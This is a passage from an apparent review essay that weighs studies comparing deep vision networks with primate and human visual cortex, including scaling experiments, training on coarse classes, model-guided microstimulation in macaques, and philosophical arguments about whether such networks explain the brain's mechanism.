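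Linsley and colleagues suggest that highly accurate networks use features that people don't. They asked people to mark the parts of photographs that mattered for recognition and compared the marks with the networks' saliency maps. As networks became more accurate, agreement rose and then fell. This evidence is weaker because the maps came from smoothed gradients, a method that has also highlighted hospital tags that a network ignored. An intervention on training gives better support, because networks trained to make their saliency maps match people's marks also became better at predicting responses in IT.

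Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. They trained versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer, and separately varied model size, amount of training and type of image. They then predicted human brain activity recorded with fMRI and with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields and shows the timing of responses more precisely than fMRI.

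All three factors mattered. Training raised the average fMRI correlation of the largest model from 0.03 to 0.09. A model trained on 10 million everyday photographs did better than models trained on as many satellite images or pictures of cells. Early layers best matched early brain responses, and late layers best matched late ones. The effect of size was consistent but small. Across four smaller models, the number of weights rose about fiftyfold, from 21 million to 1.1 billion, and the correlation rose from 0.096 to 0.107. These averages include many voxels that respond weakly to images, and the best voxel reached 0.45. Raugel and colleagues analysed the largest model, which has 7 billion weights, separately. Its correlation of 0.09 is below those of all four smaller models, so their figures don't show that the benefit of size continues beyond 1.1 billion weights.

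Mehta and Bonner varied the labels instead. They took the internal representation of a trained network such as CLIP, found the direction in which ImageNet photographs varied most, and split the photographs at the midpoint. They did the same along two more directions to get eight groups, then trained new networks from scratch with these groups as the classes. To compare a network with a brain, they computed how different each pair of images was in each system and correlated the two lists of differences. This method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), doesn't fit any weights to the brain data.

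Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched the human visual cortex and macaque inferior temporal cortex at least as well as networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They also matched people's judgements of which objects are alike more closely than any other network tested, including CLIP and DINOv3. What CLIP had learned might have shaped the labels, but networks did nearly as well when trained on eight hand-made classes that combined three distinctions (natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor). Networks trained on classes based on raw pixels did worse than untrained networks.

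The test of people's judgements may favour networks trained on coarse categories. People picked the odd one out of three objects, drawn from 1,854 kinds. Most random triplets will differ in broad category, like a gorilla, an engine and a stick of asparagus. A network that separates animals, vehicles and food can therefore do well without distinguishing dog breeds, which people can learn to tell apart.

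The three studies did not measure the same thing.

| | What varied | Brain data | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linsley and colleagues | ImageNet accuracy, across existing networks | Macaque IT | Prediction with fitted weights |
| Raugel and colleagues | Size, training and image type, within one family | Human fMRI and MEG | Prediction with fitted weights |
| Mehta and Bonner | Number of training classes, with the rest held fixed | Human fMRI and macaque IT | Similarity of image pairs, nothing fitted |

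Raugel and colleagues' results and Linsley and colleagues' results can both be true. Suppose an older family of networks has a small and a large version with brain scores of 0.50 and 0.52, and a newer, more accurate family has versions that score 0.42 and 0.44. The larger network predicts the brain better in both families, but the more accurate family still predicts it less well. Raugel and colleagues changed one factor at a time, so their experiments are better evidence about causes, but they cover only one family. Linsley and colleagues' sample is much broader, but its networks differ in many ways besides accuracy.

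When networks trained to recognise objects predicted IT well, many researchers took this as evidence that object recognition had shaped the visual system. But if networks trained on eight broad classes predict IT equally well, as in Mehta and Bonner's result, a good match can't show that the brain learned from anything as detailed as 1,000 kinds of object.

### Choosing where to stimulate a monkey's brain

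A network that only correlates with brain activity may fail to predict the effects of changing that activity. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, tested such predictions in two macaques with electrodes implanted in IT. They used CNNs with units arranged on a flat sheet, as in Topo-Omni, so that a simulated current applied at one point can spread to nearby units.

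1. Record the monkey's responses to 4,000 generated images and find the position on the model's sheet where a simulated grid of electrodes responds most similarly. This pairs each real electrode with a place in the model.
2. For each candidate electrode, generate seven images that change gradually in a way that should raise its activity.
3. Simulate a current at that place in the model and predict how far it will shift the choice between the two ends of the sequence.
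4. Stimulate the electrodes with the largest predicted shifts while the monkey makes the same choice, and compare these trials with trials without current.

In the first experiment, the predicted and actual shifts correlated at 0.58 in one monkey and 0.53 in the other, both statistically significant, but the monkeys' choices did not shift significantly in the predicted direction overall. The second experiment allowed more candidate sites but used only one monkey, because the other's implant had deteriorated. That monkey's choices did shift significantly (p = 0.043), but the correlation between predicted and actual shifts was only 0.09. Neither experiment therefore showed both that the model could predict which sites would have larger effects and that the sites chosen with it produced an overall effect.

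Mehrer and colleagues also had no time to stimulate randomly chosen sites, so the sites chosen using the model may have been no better than random ones. The correlations could also come from the images alone. If the two ends of a sequence look alike, the choice is hard, and almost any disturbance might shift it. A model could then predict the size of the shift from the images without correctly predicting the electrode's effect. Using the same images but stimulating an unrelated site would test this. The study shows that such experiments are feasible, but it provides only slight evidence that the model captures what IT does.

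### When does a network explain a brain?

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins argue in *Explanatory Models in Neuroscience* (2021) that a network can describe the brain's mechanism for vision even though it has no blood vessels, chemical signals or individual neurons that match a monkey's. They require the description to be detailed enough to run, so that it takes in images and produces the behaviour. They also require researchers to map the network to a brain by the same principles used to map one animal's brain to another's.

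The second condition addresses the objection that fitting weights is too generous. Two monkeys' neurons don't match one-to-one either, so a second monkey would fail a test that required such a match. If a weighted sum of one monkey's neurons predicts another's with a correlation of 0.6, a network that reaches 0.6 by the same method does as well as a second monkey. The comparison also limits how flexible the mapping may be, which matters because a sufficiently flexible mapping can match almost any algorithm to any network.

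This is a sensible standard, but the result depends on the images. A network could match a second monkey on photographs but fail on metamers. If people reliably agree about what a photograph shows but can't recognise the network's metamer of it, the network is less like a person than another person is, however well it scores on photographs.

In *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024), the philosopher Bojana Grujičić argues that current networks do not explain the mechanism by which brains recognise objects. Different similarity measures match different aspects of a network to a brain, and representational similarity analysis (RSA) does not establish which aspects matter for recognising objects. Grujičić attributes much of this problem to how heavily the networks idealise the brain, and doubts that they show even how a brain could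 possibly recognise objects.

Similarity scores alone can't establish that a network and a brain recognize images in the same way. Two systems can group images alike for different reasons, and networks trained on eight classes can score as well as those trained on 1,000. Stronger evidence would come from a network that correctly predicted which stimulation sites would change a monkey's choices, in which direction, and which sites would have no effect. That would be evidence about the parts that matter for recognition. Networks also seem able to show how simple operations could be done. For example, a network that detects curves by combining shorter lines shows one way connected units could do it, even if neurons do it differently.
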